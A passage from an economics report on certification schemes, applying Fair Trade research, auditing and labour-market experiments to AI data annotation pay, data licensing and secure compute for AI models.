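| Legal floor of $8 | $8.00 | 300 | $600 | $0 | $500 |
| Certificate requiring $8, premium of $0.67 | $8.00 | 300 | $800 | $200 | $500 |

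The wage requirement matters much more than the premium. Developers spend less on the $8 certificate than on the unconditional premium, and workers gain nearly five times as much. The premium serves only to persuade the employer to join, and it has to rise with the required wage, from $0.20 an hour for a $7 wage to $1.29 for $9 and $2 for $10.

The even split of the $1 premium follows from assuming that the labour supply curve is a straight line. If the elasticity of supply, *e*, is instead the same at every wage, workers get a share *e* / (1 + *e*) of the premium. At the elasticity of 0.1 that Dube and colleagues estimated for Mechanical Turk, they would get 9 cents of each dollar. Where employers compete hard for annotators, nearly all of the premium would reach the annotators. A wage floor would be more likely to reduce employment there, because employers would have less profit to pay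 for it.

### Workers outside the scheme

A scheme that covers some employers also affects people who work for the others. Podhorsky (2015), in *A positive analysis of Fairtrade certification*, models coffee farmers who sell to a few powerful intermediaries. In the model, Fairtrade gives some farmers another way to sell, which reduces the intermediaries' power, so even farmers outside the programme earn more.

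To see the mechanism in the simpler annotation example, suppose a certified cooperative opens in the town and hires 50 hours of labour a day at $8 an hour. The original company now has to offer 3 + 0.02*L* dollars an hour to attract *L* hours, because some of its cheapest labour has gone. Its best choice becomes 175 hours at $6.50. Its remaining workers get a raise of 50 cents an hour, although their employer is not certified.

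Podhorsky also compares Fairtrade with giving farmers the money directly. When there are few intermediaries, the programme transfers income more efficiently, provided the Fairtrade price isn't too far above the efficient one. When there are many, the direct transfer is better at any Fairtrade price high enough to have an effect. The table above shows why. Developers' $200 in premiums brought workers $500 because the wage requirement also offset some of the employer's market power. Without that market power, workers would gain no more than the premiums themselves. *'Fair Trade' Coffee and the Mitigation of Local Oligopsony Power* reaches a compatible result by assuming that Fair Trade buyers care about growers' welfare, which reduces the distortion that other buyers cause.

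*'Made in Dignity'* (Baland, Duprez and colleagues, 2026) also models traders who underpay producers, but it finds that a label can never make everyone better off. If the premium covers the costs of labelling, shoppers gain and unlabelled producers lose.

The loss comes from lower prices for unlabelled goods. Shoppers in the model spend a fixed share of their income on the good, say $100 on 100 units at $1 each. Suppose 10 units get a label, and shoppers will pay 50 percent more for a labelled unit than for an unlabelled one. Total spending is still $100, so the price of an unlabelled unit falls to about 95 cents, while a labelled one sells for about $1.43. The traders who buy unlabelled goods then pay their producers less. The effect reverses if labelling cuts output a lot, because the shortage raises the price of unlabelled goods.

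Some labelled producers lose too. In the model, each producer has a favourite trader, perhaps a nearby one or a relative, and some leave that trader for a labelled one whose better terms barely make up for the change. Extending the label to more traders also hurts the producers who already have it. All these effects are weaker where traders have more power, because producers tied to a trader don't switch. Baland and colleagues point out that this is where one would most want a label to work.

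The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about size. In Podhorsky's model, the programme is too small to move the world price, and there are so few intermediaries that losing a supplier affects them. Baland and colleagues' model has so many traders that an unlabelled one can ignore what labelled ones pay. A small certification scheme in a town with one or two annotation companies probably resembles the first case. A scheme covering much of the world's annotation could resemble the second, particularly if developers paid for certified hours out of a fixed budget and had less left for uncertified ones.

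Uncertified suppliers can also lose because buyers think worse of them, as with the middle vendor who drops out when the best vendor gets a certificate. *Welfare Effects of Certification under Latent Adverse Selection* (Creane, Jeitschko and Sim, 2019) finds that a free certificate raises total welfare if it is perfectly accurate, but can lower welfare if it has enough errors.

Certification can also shift bad conditions to uncertified work instead of improving them. Auriol and Schilizzi (2015), in *Quality Signaling through Certification in Developing Countries*, review a 2009 model by Baland and Duprez of labels certifying that a product involved no child labour. In the model, when the label is easy to get, adults take over children's jobs in export industries and children take over the adults' jobs in industries that serve the home market. An annotation vendor could do something similar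 by putting its best-paid staff on certified contracts and everyone else on the rest. Every certified hour would meet the standard, but average pay at the vendor might not change. A certificate that covers the whole company would prevent this, but badly paid work could still move to another company.

### Security that benefits strangers

Suppose an upgrade costs a data centre $4 million a year and lowers the yearly chance that someone steals a developer's model from 2 percent to 1 percent. A theft would cost the developer $300 million and do $1.2 billion of damage to other people. The upgrade is worth $3 million a year to the developer and $12 million to everyone else. These benefits exceed its cost, but the developer will pay at most $3 million a year extra for it, so the data centre does not upgrade.

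Even a perfectly accurate certificate does not raise the $3 million that the upgrade is worth to the developer. If the upgrade cost $2 million, a certificate could help, because the developer would be willing to pay that much once it could tell a secure data centre from an insecure one.

Public-spirited customers might contribute something, but each would be paying for a tiny reduction in a risk that everyone shares, and each can leave the paying to others. Baland and colleagues likewise argue that free-riding leaves too little labelled production when the benefit of an environmental label is a public good. Auriol and Schilizzi also cite a 2006 model by Matthew Kotchen in which introducing a green product can harm the environment if people buy it in place of direct contributions they would otherwise have made.

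**A tax** makes the data centre's operator, or its customers, pay for the risk to others. If the operator of an insecure data centre owes an extra $12 million a year, the $4 million upgrade costs less than the tax, and the operator is free to find a cheaper way to get the same security. But the government has to estimate the harm, and nobody has good figures for the damage a stolen model might do. If the government estimates the external harm at $500,000 a year, the operator won't upgrade, and if it estimates $100 million, operators will spend far too much on security or move abroad. The government also has to find out which data centres are secure, so a tax of this kind would need something very like a certificate.

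With **liability**, a court adds up the harm afterwards, so nobody has to estimate it in advance. Liability deters a company only to the extent that the company can pay and victims can prove their case. An operator with $50 million in assets can't lose more than that, so cutting the chance of theft by one percentage point saves it only $500,000 a year in expected damages. Even with the developer's $3 million, that is less than the $4 million cost. Compulsory insurance would help where companies can't pay. Proof may be harder, because someone would have to trace a cyberattack or a pathogen back to a stolen model and then to a particular data centre. If victims manage this after only one theft in twenty, even a very rich operator faces $600,000 a year in expected damages instead of $12 million.

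**A mandatory minimum standard** requires the upgrade. The government doesn't have to put a price on the harm to each victim, and an operator can't avoid the upgrade by lacking money. But the same rule applies to data centres with very different risks. Suppose there are ten, and only three host models worth stealing. Upgrading all ten costs $40 million and brings $45 million in benefits, but upgrading only those three would bring the same benefits for $12 million. Operators also have no reason to go beyond the minimum.

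### Who sets the minimum

The classic analysis of minimum standards concerns quality that buyers can't observe, not harm to outsiders. In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*, Leland (1979) examined whether a minimum quality standard could fix Akerlof's market for lemons. He found that such a standard raises welfare in a number of cases but generally doesn't achieve the best possible outcome.

The three datasets in the lemons example, worth $100,000, $60,000 and $20,000 to a developer and 80 percent as much to their owners, illustrate both points. With no certificate and no rule, only the worst dataset sells, for a gain of $4,000. If a law bans datasets worth less than $60,000 to the developer, the two that remain are worth $80,000 on average. The developer offers that price and both owners accept, which raises the gain to $32,000. The gain would be $36,000 if all three sold, but the law blocks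 the sale of the worst dataset, which is worth $4,000 more to the developer than to its owner.

If the government can check quality well enough to enforce the ban, it could publish its findings instead, and all three would sell. This is the main argument for certification over licensing, and according to the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland accepted that certification would probably be better even where licensing helps. The argument holds best when buyers bear the consequences of their choices, as they do when they knowingly pick a poor dataset. It is much weaker for secure compute, because most of the consequences of knowingly picking an insecure data centre fall on people other than the buyer.

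Leland also concluded that an industry setting its own standard will probably set it too high. In the dataset example, the owner of the best dataset gains nothing from the $60,000 minimum, because the $80,000 price is the least that owner would accept. With a $100,000 minimum, only the best dataset would be legal, and it would sell for $100,000. Its owner would gain $20,000, and so would have good reason to argue for the higher minimum if they sat on the standards committee, even though the total gain would fall from $32,000 to $20,000.

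In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger confirms that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable, and argues that the lemons problem alone does not justify one. Some of Leland's other conclusions, including that markets with this problem will generally supply too little quality, fail in Metzger's model when suppliers' opportunity costs are decreasing.

Strict standards also favour incumbents because much of the cost of meeting them is fixed. Auriol and Schilizzi, whose main example is certified seed for farmers, show that when firms have to sink money into making their quality credible, few can afford it and prices are high. If the operators in a market together earn $200 million a year before certification costs, the market has room for twenty when certification costs each of them $10 million a year, but only four when it costs $50 million. A large cloud provider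 that already meets a demanding security standard could benefit from a law that imposes it on everybody. Auriol and Schilizzi's remedy is a single independent certifier, funded by a charge on consumers or by the government, so that firms don't each pay to build their own credibility, though somebody would have to control the certifier's fees.

Voluntary labels may have the opposite weakness. Research at the University of Florida (2025) suggests that competition between the two main fair trade certifiers in the United States brings more products into the mainstream but may weaken standards and leave farmers with less.

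### Paying for data that anyone can copy

Data pose a further difficulty because the right price for using a dataset differs from the right price for creating one. Data are non-rival, so any price that turns away a user wastes the benefit that user would have gained. But if the price is zero, nobody earns anything by making the next dataset.

Suppose a dataset costs $20,000 to collect, and four developers value it at $20,000, $14,000, $10,000 and $4,000. It is well worth making, since its combined value to them is $48,000. The owner earns most by charging $10,000, which brings in $30,000 from three buyers and excludes the fourth. Suppose a certificate then requires a premium of $3,000 per licence for the people who contributed data. At $10,000, the owner would keep $7,000 from each of three buyers, or $21,000. At $14,000, it would keep $11,000 from each of two, or $22,000. The owner therefore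 raises the price, the third buyer drops out, and contributors receive $6,000 from the two remaining licences.

A single payment of $6,000 to contributors when the data are collected would have been better for almost everyone. It doesn't grow with the number of licences, so the owner has no reason to raise the price. Three developers use the data instead of two, contributors get the same money, and the owner's profit is $4,000 instead of $2,000. But contributors don't share in the proceeds if the dataset is a great success.

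Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that buyers in large data deals already mostly pay a flat fee for access over a set period, usually without exclusivity. Public funding can make data free to users, as it has for the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of molecular structures. Taxpayers then pay for the data, and somebody has to decide which data to fund.

*Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) examines how outcomes depend on who owns data. In the model, people generate data whenever they consume something, such as when a car records each mile it drives, and any number of firms can use the same data to improve their products. People dislike having their data spread around. Firms that own data sell little of it because they worry that a competitor will use it to take over their market. In a numerical example, the share of data that other firms get to use and the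 resulting welfare are as follows.

| Who controls the data | Share used by other firms | Welfare relative to the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| An ideal planner | 56% | 100% |
| Consumers | 49% | 99.5% |
| Firms | 13% | 92.5% |
| Nobody may sell data | 0% | 39.6% |

Consumers come close to the ideal because they weigh their privacy against the price and don't care which firm goes out of business. They still sell slightly too little, since firms' market power keeps the price of data down. The ban does badly because each firm can learn only from its own customers.

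Jones and Tonetti say that their figures are illustrations, not estimates for a real economy. The model assumes that every firm's data are equally useful to every other firm. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, a US research centre, objects that the conclusions depend on how the model defines data and rivalry. A more important limit for training data is that the model treats data as a by-product that appears whether or not anyone pays for it, unlike a novel or a set of expert-written physics problems. In slides from 2020, Jones and Tonetti list a weaker incentive to collect and create data among the drawbacks of forced sharing.

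*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) models how much effort creators put into their work. In the model, creators make no effort if an AI company can take their content for free. This overstates the effect, since people also write for reasons other than payment. Giving creators full property rights doesn't solve the problem in the model when there is only one buyer.

Suppose a creator's work is unlike anyone else's and each unit of effort *h* adds $1 of value. An extra unit of effort costs the creator *c* × *h*, so the efficient amount is *h* = 1/*c*. To get effort *h*, the buyer has to pay *c* × *h* for every unit, or *ch*² in all. The buyer's profit, *h* − *ch*², is highest at *h* = 1/(2*c*), half the efficient amount. The same thing happened in the annotation monopsony, where the company hired 200 hours instead of the efficient 400.

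Creators whose work resembles other people's lose less of their incentive than original creators do. When everyone reduces effort, similar work becomes less redundant, so the buyer has more use for it. Original work gets no such boost because it was never redundant. Dai and colleagues call this an originality penalty. In a large market made up entirely of creators whose work is similar, effort is about 79 percent of the efficient level.

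Their solution is an intermediary that bargains for all creators together and pays them partly by effort and partly in fixed sums. This restores the efficient outcome, assuming the intermediary knows everything it needs to about each creator's work. A certificate could provide some of that information, but it would not give creators the bargaining power they gain by negotiating together.

Payment can also shift creators from selling their work to supplying training data. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform, similar to a stock photo site, that sells two creators' work alongside images from an AI trained on it. If the platform pays nothing for training data, it has to ensure that both creators sell enough to cover their costs, because otherwise they will leave and take their data with them. Once it must share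 AI revenue with them, they stay even if they sell nothing. The platform then raises the price of human-made work, and the lower-quality creator's sales fall to zero, even though the AI is no better or cheaper than before.

Both creators earn more under compensation, and total welfare rises, but consumers are worse off. Whether this is a success depends on whether the aim was to get creators paid or to keep people buying their work. The result also depends on creators being able to withdraw their data. Writers whose books are already in a training set cannot threaten to do this, so a platform would have less reason to protect their sales.

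### Failures and remedies

| Failure | Voluntary certificate | Premium per unit | Legal minimum (wage or quality) | Tax or liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden quality | Best fit if accurate and cheap | Rewards quality only if inspectors verify it | Removes the worst goods, along with cheap ones that some buyers want | Liability for false claims helps if buyers can eventually detect them |
| Externality, as with secure compute | Works only up to the buyer's own benefit | Same limit, plus free-riding among buyers | Works without putting a price on harm, but overcharges low-risk firms and may favour incumbents | Best fit if officials can estimate the harm, or if victims can prove it and firms can pay |
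| Monopsony in data work | Raises pay only if it requires a wage and buyers cover the employer's lost profit | Employer keeps part, even if buyers pay workers directly | Wage floor raises pay and hours until it exceeds the value of the work | Little direct effect on pay |
| Non-rival data | One inspection can cover every licence | Shuts out worthwhile uses; a one-off payment avoids this | Can require records of provenance, but does not pay for new data | Taxes can fund new data and leave use free |

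## Experiments on buyers, auditors and pay

In the annotation example, an extra $0.67 an hour was enough to get an employer to join a certification scheme that required an $8 wage. That assumes somebody will pay the extra $0.67 and the auditor will report honestly on whether workers get $8. Field experiments have tested similar assumptions, though with coffee shoppers and textile mills rather than AI developers and their suppliers. Other experiments have examined whether workers avoid badly rated employers and how pay affects annotators' work. If treating annotators better doesn't improve the labels they produce, a labour certificate may still be worth having, but it won't make AI systems safer.

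### What shoppers pay for a label

*Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015) reports two experiments run in 26 New England stores of a US grocery chain in 2008 and 2009. Both used the chain's two best-selling Fair Trade coffees, a French Roast at $11.99 a pound and a blend at $10.99, which shoppers scooped from bulk bins. No other bulk coffee in the stores was Fair Trade.

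In the first experiment, half the stores put a Fair Trade label on the two bins for four weeks. The other half used a label of the same size and colour that gave only the brand name, in case any new label attracts customers. The groups then swapped labels. The Fair Trade label raised sales of the two coffees by about 10 percent. Some of the increase probably came from customers switching from neighbouring bins, since sales of an unlabelled, darker French roast fell by about 9 percent. Total sales of bulk coffee rose by 1.6 percent, which could easily be due to chance.

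The second experiment raised the price of both coffees by $1 a pound, with a label stating that the higher price supported Fair Trade. French Roast sales held steady, while sales of the blend fell by about 30 percent. Shoppers' responses to past promotions suggest that a price rise of that size would normally cut sales of either coffee by roughly a third. The label therefore seems to have prevented nearly all of the loss for French Roast and very little of it for the blend. The French Roast estimate is imprecise, with a 90 percent confidence interval running from a 13 percent fall in sales to an 18 percent rise.

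Buyers of the blend could easily switch to a Colombian coffee that was still on sale at $10.99. Sales of the Colombian coffee rose by about 16 percent, although this estimate is also imprecise. Based on the stores' average weekly sales, the two Fair Trade bins would have brought in around $305 a week, roughly the same as before, from 9 percent less coffee.

The label raised sales by only a tenth even though it cost shoppers nothing, a much weaker response than surveys would have predicted. In a 2006 survey that Hainmueller and colleagues cite, more than 75 percent of US coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound extra for Fair Trade coffee, and more than half said they would pay a dollar or more. Fair Trade had little more than 3 percent of the US retail coffee market at around that time, though this partly reflects how many shops stocked it. *The Socially Conscious Consumer?*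 (Hainmueller and Hiscox, 2015) describes a similar gap for labour standards. People say in surveys that they care deeply about sweatshops, but the market for goods made under fair conditions is small.

Hainmueller and colleagues think survey answers partly reflect a wish to look good. Answering is also free, whereas a shopper has to pay the extra dollar. The interviewer brings up the label and explains it, while the shopper has to notice a two-inch sticker and care about it more than price or habit. A survey on chatbots trained with licensed data or well-paid annotation would have the same problems, so it would be safer to treat its figures as an upper limit.

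The experiment took place in stores where more than half the adults living nearby had a university degree, which is not typical of the United States. Each test lasted about two months, too short to show whether shoppers get tired of paying extra. The chain had no data on individual customers, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the people who paid the extra dollar were regular buyers or new ones.

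Predicting what an AI developer would do from this is harder still. A shopper may enjoy helping farmers, but a purchasing manager has less reason to spend the company's money on that feeling. The manager will often have several quotes for nearly identical work, much like the blend's buyers, who could switch to a cheaper coffee in the next bin. But a company may also pay for a certificate to avoid a lawsuit or a damaging news story, risks that coffee shoppers don't face.

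A company can also absorb the cost of certification. Before the experiment, the grocery chain charged no more for Fair Trade coffee than for similar coffee, and Hainmueller and colleagues report that most of the largest US coffee retailers do the same. Certification raises the price of the raw beans, which is only a small part of the price in the shop. If annotation is a similarly small part of the cost of a large model, a developer could pay for certified work without charging its users more. A few executives at a few companies would then make the decision, and their choices are hard to predict from the average behaviour of thousands of shoppers.

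### Auditors that the factory doesn't choose

Buyers waste their money if the certificate is false. The firm under inspection usually chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year if the report is unfavourable. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when the firm can't choose its auditor.

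The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, for which an auditor visited three times and measured air and water pollution. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw its licence for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

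The trial covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the ordinary system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

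Near the end of the trial, the engineers also rechecked some of the plants under the ordinary system, without using the results to reward or punish anyone. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to comply but high enough to be believable. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings falsely showed compliance.

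The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more pollution at the plants they had been assigned to, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued, as 39 percent of auditors' particle readings at these plants still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the engineers' readings.

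Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, and the reductions came mostly from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, so plants seem to have cut pollution where an honest report was likely to lead to a harsh penalty.

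Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the trial can't show which of them mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped, but the trial had no randomised comparison for that component alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody rechecked the readings, and an auditor who faced rechecks but still depended on plants for work would profit from a reputation for leniency.

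A scheme for data work could copy most of this. An annotation company would pay its certification fee into a common fund, the fund would assign an auditor, and a second team would recheck a fifth of the audits. The second team could compare payroll records with bank transfers and interview different workers. Unlike river samples, workers who are afraid of losing their jobs can be coached, so rechecks would be more reliable on pay than on bullying or unpaid overtime.

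The compulsion behind the Gujarat audits is harder to copy. A Gujarat plant that files no audit risks closure, and the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about 10 percent of the plants in the year before the study. An annotation company that dislikes its assigned auditor can give up the certificate or find a more lenient certifier. Randomly assigning auditors would probably work only if large developers refused to buy from companies outside the scheme, or if a law required the audit.

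Honest auditing also costs more. Auditors in the trial received nearly twice the usual price, and if a recheck costs as much as an audit, rechecking a fifth of audits brings the total to about 2.25 times the usual price. An annotation company that had paid $0.10 per certified hour would then pay about $0.22. In the free-entry model, with a $1 premium, companies would stop joining once the share of certified hours sold to certified buyers fell to 22 percent, instead of 10 percent. There would be less excess certification, though companies would still gain nothing on average. If donors or developers paid for the audits instead, certification would be free to the companies, and they would keep joining as long as there was any chance of a premium. The money can therefore go through a central fund, but it should come from the companies that seek certification.

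### Ratings that workers can look up

A bad report might also hurt an employer by driving away workers. Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov (2020) studied this on Amazon Mechanical Turk in *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?*. Employers there could reject finished work and keep it without paying, and workers had no right of appeal. Many workers protected themselves with Turkopticon, a free browser add-on that showed other workers' ratings of each employer. Volunteers ran it, anyone could post a review and nobody inspected the employers, so it was not a certificate.

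In one experiment, researchers opened 36 employer accounts and posted fake reviews that gave 12 a good reputation and 12 a bad one, leaving 12 with no reviews. The accounts took turns offering the same 20-cent task, finding the alcoholic drinks on a grocery receipt. Over three days, employers with good reputations received work about twice as fast as those with bad ones. The difference was 84 percent after the researchers adjusted for the day and hour and left out the last 12 hours. They excluded those hours because, on the third afternoon, a worker noticed that the reviews looked fake and posted a list of the accounts online.

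A second experiment, covering about 600 tasks, tested whether real ratings were accurate. One research assistant picked tasks from employers with good, bad or no ratings, and another did the tasks without knowing the employers' ratings. The first row of the table comes from the fake accounts and the others from the second experiment.

| | Good ratings | No ratings | Bad ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
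| Speed of recruiting (bad ratings = 1) | 1.84 | 1.36 | 1 |
| Advertised pay per task | $0.28 | $0.16 | $0.28 |
| Share of work rejected | 1.3% | 4.3% | 7.1% |
| Days until the employer's decision | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Actual pay per hour | $2.83 | $1.96 | $1.99 |

Employers with good and bad ratings advertised the same pay per task, but those with good ratings paid about 40 percent more per hour. Most of the difference arose because badly rated employers' tasks took longer, and about a fifth came from unpaid work. The ratings were informative about hourly pay, even though nobody had verified them. They were much less help in finding a decent wage, since even the well-rated employers paid only $2.83 an hour, well below the US federal minimum of $7.25. All the hourly figures come from one person's work.

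These experiments show that a good reputation benefited employers, but Benson and colleagues did not test whether employers treated workers better to earn one. There is some reason to doubt that they did, because about 22 percent of the employers on Turkopticon had clearly bad ratings, and many of them kept the same name even though opening a new account took little more than filling in forms.

Turkopticon also crashed seven times during the period that Benson and colleagues studied, for about ten hours on average. Badly rated employers recruited almost as well during the crashes as before, probably because they relied on workers who never looked at the ratings. When the researchers asked 100 workers how they chose unfamiliar employers, only 55 mentioned Turkopticon. The crashes hurt little-known employers with good ratings, while well-known ones gained. A certificate might likewise be most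 valuable to a new annotation company that treats people well but is not yet well known.

Mechanical Turk workers responded far less to advertised pay than to reputation. Dube and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that offered 1,800 workers 3, 4 or 5 cents to classify a product review. Of the 600 people in each group, 357 accepted at 3 cents, 351 at 4 cents and 371 at 5 cents, so raising pay by two thirds, from 3 to 5 cents, brought in only 14 more people. Workers also responded weakly in the other experiments, which varied pay from nothing to $1.50. From workers' decisions to start a task and to carry on with it, Dube and colleagues calculate that employers who fully used their wage-setting power would pay less than 20 percent of what the work was worth to them.

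Dube and colleagues attribute this power to workers' different tastes in tasks and to the difficulty of comparing tasks, rather than to a shortage of employers. Workers could not sort tasks by actual hourly pay. The advertised price is a poor guide to hourly pay if one 28-cent task takes two minutes and another takes ten, which may be why ratings attracted workers more effectively than a higher price did.

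If ratings made employers easier to compare, pay could matter more in workers' choices, and employers would lose some of their power. For example, if the elasticity of labour supply rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the lowest wage in the simple monopsony formula would rise from 9 percent of the work's value to 33 percent. Neither study measured whether Turkopticon had this effect.

A certificate that workers can see could therefore benefit an annotation company even if no developer pays a premium for it. If the certificate attracts workers faster, the company saves on recruitment or can take on larger contracts. But this works only where workers can easily switch employers, as they can on Mechanical Turk.

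### Better pay and better labels

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) cites several 2024 studies in which training on preference labels (human rankings of a chatbot's answers) worked significantly worse when the labels contained random errors or ranked the worse answer above the better one. If better pay reduced such errors, a labour certificate would improve safety as well as workers' lives.

The older crowdsourcing experiments are discouraging. Mason and Watts, cited by Benson and colleagues, found that higher pay on Mechanical Turk increased the amount of work people did but not its quality. Benson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave employers fake reputations. Workers spent an average of 136 seconds on a receipt for employers with good ratings and 121 seconds for those with bad ratings, but 61 to 63 percent of receipts were error-free whatever the employer's reputation. These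 were short tasks with an obvious right answer. Extra care might matter more when a worker has to judge whether a chatbot's medical advice is dangerous.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) tested annotators recruited on Prolific, using a public dataset of preference labels about safety. The experimenters mixed check questions with known answers into the ordinary ones and offered a bonus for getting the checks right. Annotators who passed the checks were also more accurate on the other questions. Check questions are therefore a good way to find careful annotators, but the study doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because it compared types of check question, not amounts of pay. The experimenters also chose ordinary questions for which a trained model gave one answer a probability above 90 percent, so the results may not apply to difficult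 cases.

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected tables of emissions data that an AI had already filled in. Performance-based pay led them to make slightly more corrections, including unnecessary ones, but the effect was too small to matter. Their attitude to AI made more difference, and those who liked AI least were the most accurate because they let fewer of its mistakes through. For such checking, a developer might gain more from choosing sceptical annotators than from paying bonuses.

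The way annotators are paid may matter more than the amount. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of earlier research, warns that a flat fee per item encourages people to rush. At 10 cents an item, an annotator who takes 30 seconds per item earns $12 an hour, while one who takes a minute earns $6. The review finds that bonuses for accuracy can help, depending on how hard the task is and how clear the marking criteria are.

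A certificate that required hourly pay would remove the penalty for being careful. It would also raise the price of each label, by about 10 percent if output fell as much as it did in Herbst's data-entry experiment. A developer that cares only about quality would accept the higher price if the labels became accurate enough, but Herbst's result concerns output and does not show whether hourly pay would improve accuracy that much.

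An auditor who only asks workers whether they feel fairly treated could miss a large pay cut. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), 382 people did repeated tasks under a human manager, an AI manager or a mixture of the two. The AI gave lower ratings and cut pay by 40 percent, yet workers' motivation and sense of fairness did not suffer. Dong and colleagues attribute this to a weaker emotional reaction to being judged by a machine, and warn that it could make exploitation easier to miss. The result also weakens the argument that low pay harms labels by demoralising annotators, although the experiment measured motivation rather than label accuracy.

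None of these recent experiments randomly varied how much annotators earned and then measured the quality of their labels. Such a trial would not be hard to run. A developer could pay some annotators $8 an hour and others $16 to compare the same chatbot answers, check their labels against expert judgements, and train a model on each group's labels. The developer would need to recruit everyone at the same advertised wage and raise some people's pay afterwards, to separate the effect of pay on effort from its effect on who applies.

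Even if higher pay did improve labels, a developer might find it cheaper to improve accuracy by having more than one person label each item. In the receipt task, workers identified items correctly 89 percent of the time. Benson and colleagues calculate that asking two people, and a third if they disagreed, would raise accuracy to about 97 percent and the cost per item from 3 cents to about 7, without any improvement in wages or conditions. But the calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently. If annotators in a hurry all tend to prefer the longer or more confident answer, additional annotators will often repeat the same mistake. In that case, better conditions could be worth more to a developer, provided they gave annotators time to read both answers properly.

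## Price and income records from certified coffee

None of the experiments on shoppers, auditors and annotators traced a buyer's extra payment to the people who did the work. Researchers have come closer with coffee, using sales records and household surveys that cover most of the years from 1997 to 2014.

Coffee suits this kind of study because ordinary coffee has a public benchmark, the New York futures price, and Fairtrade International publishes its minimum price and premium. Anyone can therefore calculate how much extra a certified sale should have brought on a given day. The benchmark also swings widely, so researchers can compare years when the minimum raised the price with years when it had no effect. Coffee also offers many producers to study, since coffee growers make up 40 percent of all Fair Trade farmers, according to Fairtrade International's *Monitoring Report 17th Edition*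 (2026).

### How the price rules work

A Fair Trade buyer pays the market price or a minimum price, whichever is higher, plus a fixed premium. Certified coffee therefore earns the most above the market price when that price is low. On 1 December 2026, Fairtrade International (2026) raised the minimum price for washed arabica, which makes up more than 80 percent of Fair Trade coffee, from $1.80 to $2.00 a pound and left the premium at 20 cents. The minimum price had no effect in the two years before the change, because the market price had stayed above $2.00 since March 2024.

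Inspectors check, among other things, that a cooperative is democratic, keeps transparent accounts and limits the use of certain pesticides. Members receive only part of the fixed premium as money. Fairtrade International (2025) reports that in 2023 cooperatives spent a quarter of the premium on financial benefits for farmers and two thirds on improving production and developing their organisations.

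### The same beans at two prices

De Janvry and colleagues studied a large Central American association of coffee cooperatives. Its records for 1997 to 2009 cover 11,226 deliveries from cooperatives and 3,764 sales to foreign buyers. The association could legally sell all its coffee as Fair Trade but could not find enough buyers, so it sometimes sold part of a delivery as Fair Trade and the rest as ordinary coffee. It did this within a single month for 1,451 deliveries. Since both parts came from the same delivery, differences in bean quality cannot explain the difference in price.

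In 2001, when coffee was very cheap, the Fair Trade part of a delivery sold for 61 cents a pound more than the rest. From 2006 to 2008, when the market price was above the Fair Trade minimum, the difference was only 3 to 9 cents.

The association sold at most about a quarter of its certified coffee at Fair Trade prices. The share fell to 13 percent during the years of low market prices, when the premium was largest, and rose to 27 percent by 2008–09. A cooperative would normally want to sell more certified coffee when the premium is high, so the pattern suggests that too many certified sellers were competing for limited demand. The 27 percent is also close to the 30 percent at which the free-entry condition predicts entry should stop, given a certification cost of 3 cents a pound and a premium of 10 cents.

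The premium was about 60 cents a pound in 2001–03, but it averaged only 10.3 cents a pound across all the association's certified coffee. The price floor also did little to steady prices. The standard deviation of the association's prices was 32.0 cents, compared with an estimated 32.4 cents without Fair Trade. The standard deviation would have been 14.2 cents if the association had sold everything on Fair Trade terms.

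After certification costs, the association's cooperatives gained an average of 2.4 cents a pound over the 13 years, while the benchmark price averaged $1.07. From 2005 to 2009 they lost an average of 1.3 cents. The gain over the whole period depends heavily on timing, because certification was free until 2004 and the worst of the price slump came before then. If cooperatives had paid 3 cents a pound for certification throughout, the average gain would have been about 0.8 cents, close to the zero expected under free entry.

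A gain of 2.4 cents a pound is worth about $51 a year to the median grower in a Guatemalan cooperative if the cooperative passes on all of it. But growers received only about 38 percent of the ordinary market price, and the same share of the gain would be $19. The median grower's coffee sales were $502.

### Mills and households in Costa Rica

*The Effects of Fair Trade Certification* (Dragusanu, Montero and Nunn, 2022) uses records from every coffee mill in Costa Rica from 1999 to 2014. Mills there buy freshly picked coffee from farmers, process it and sell the beans. Of the 329 mills, 24 held a Fair Trade certificate at some point, and most of those belonged to farmers' cooperatives.

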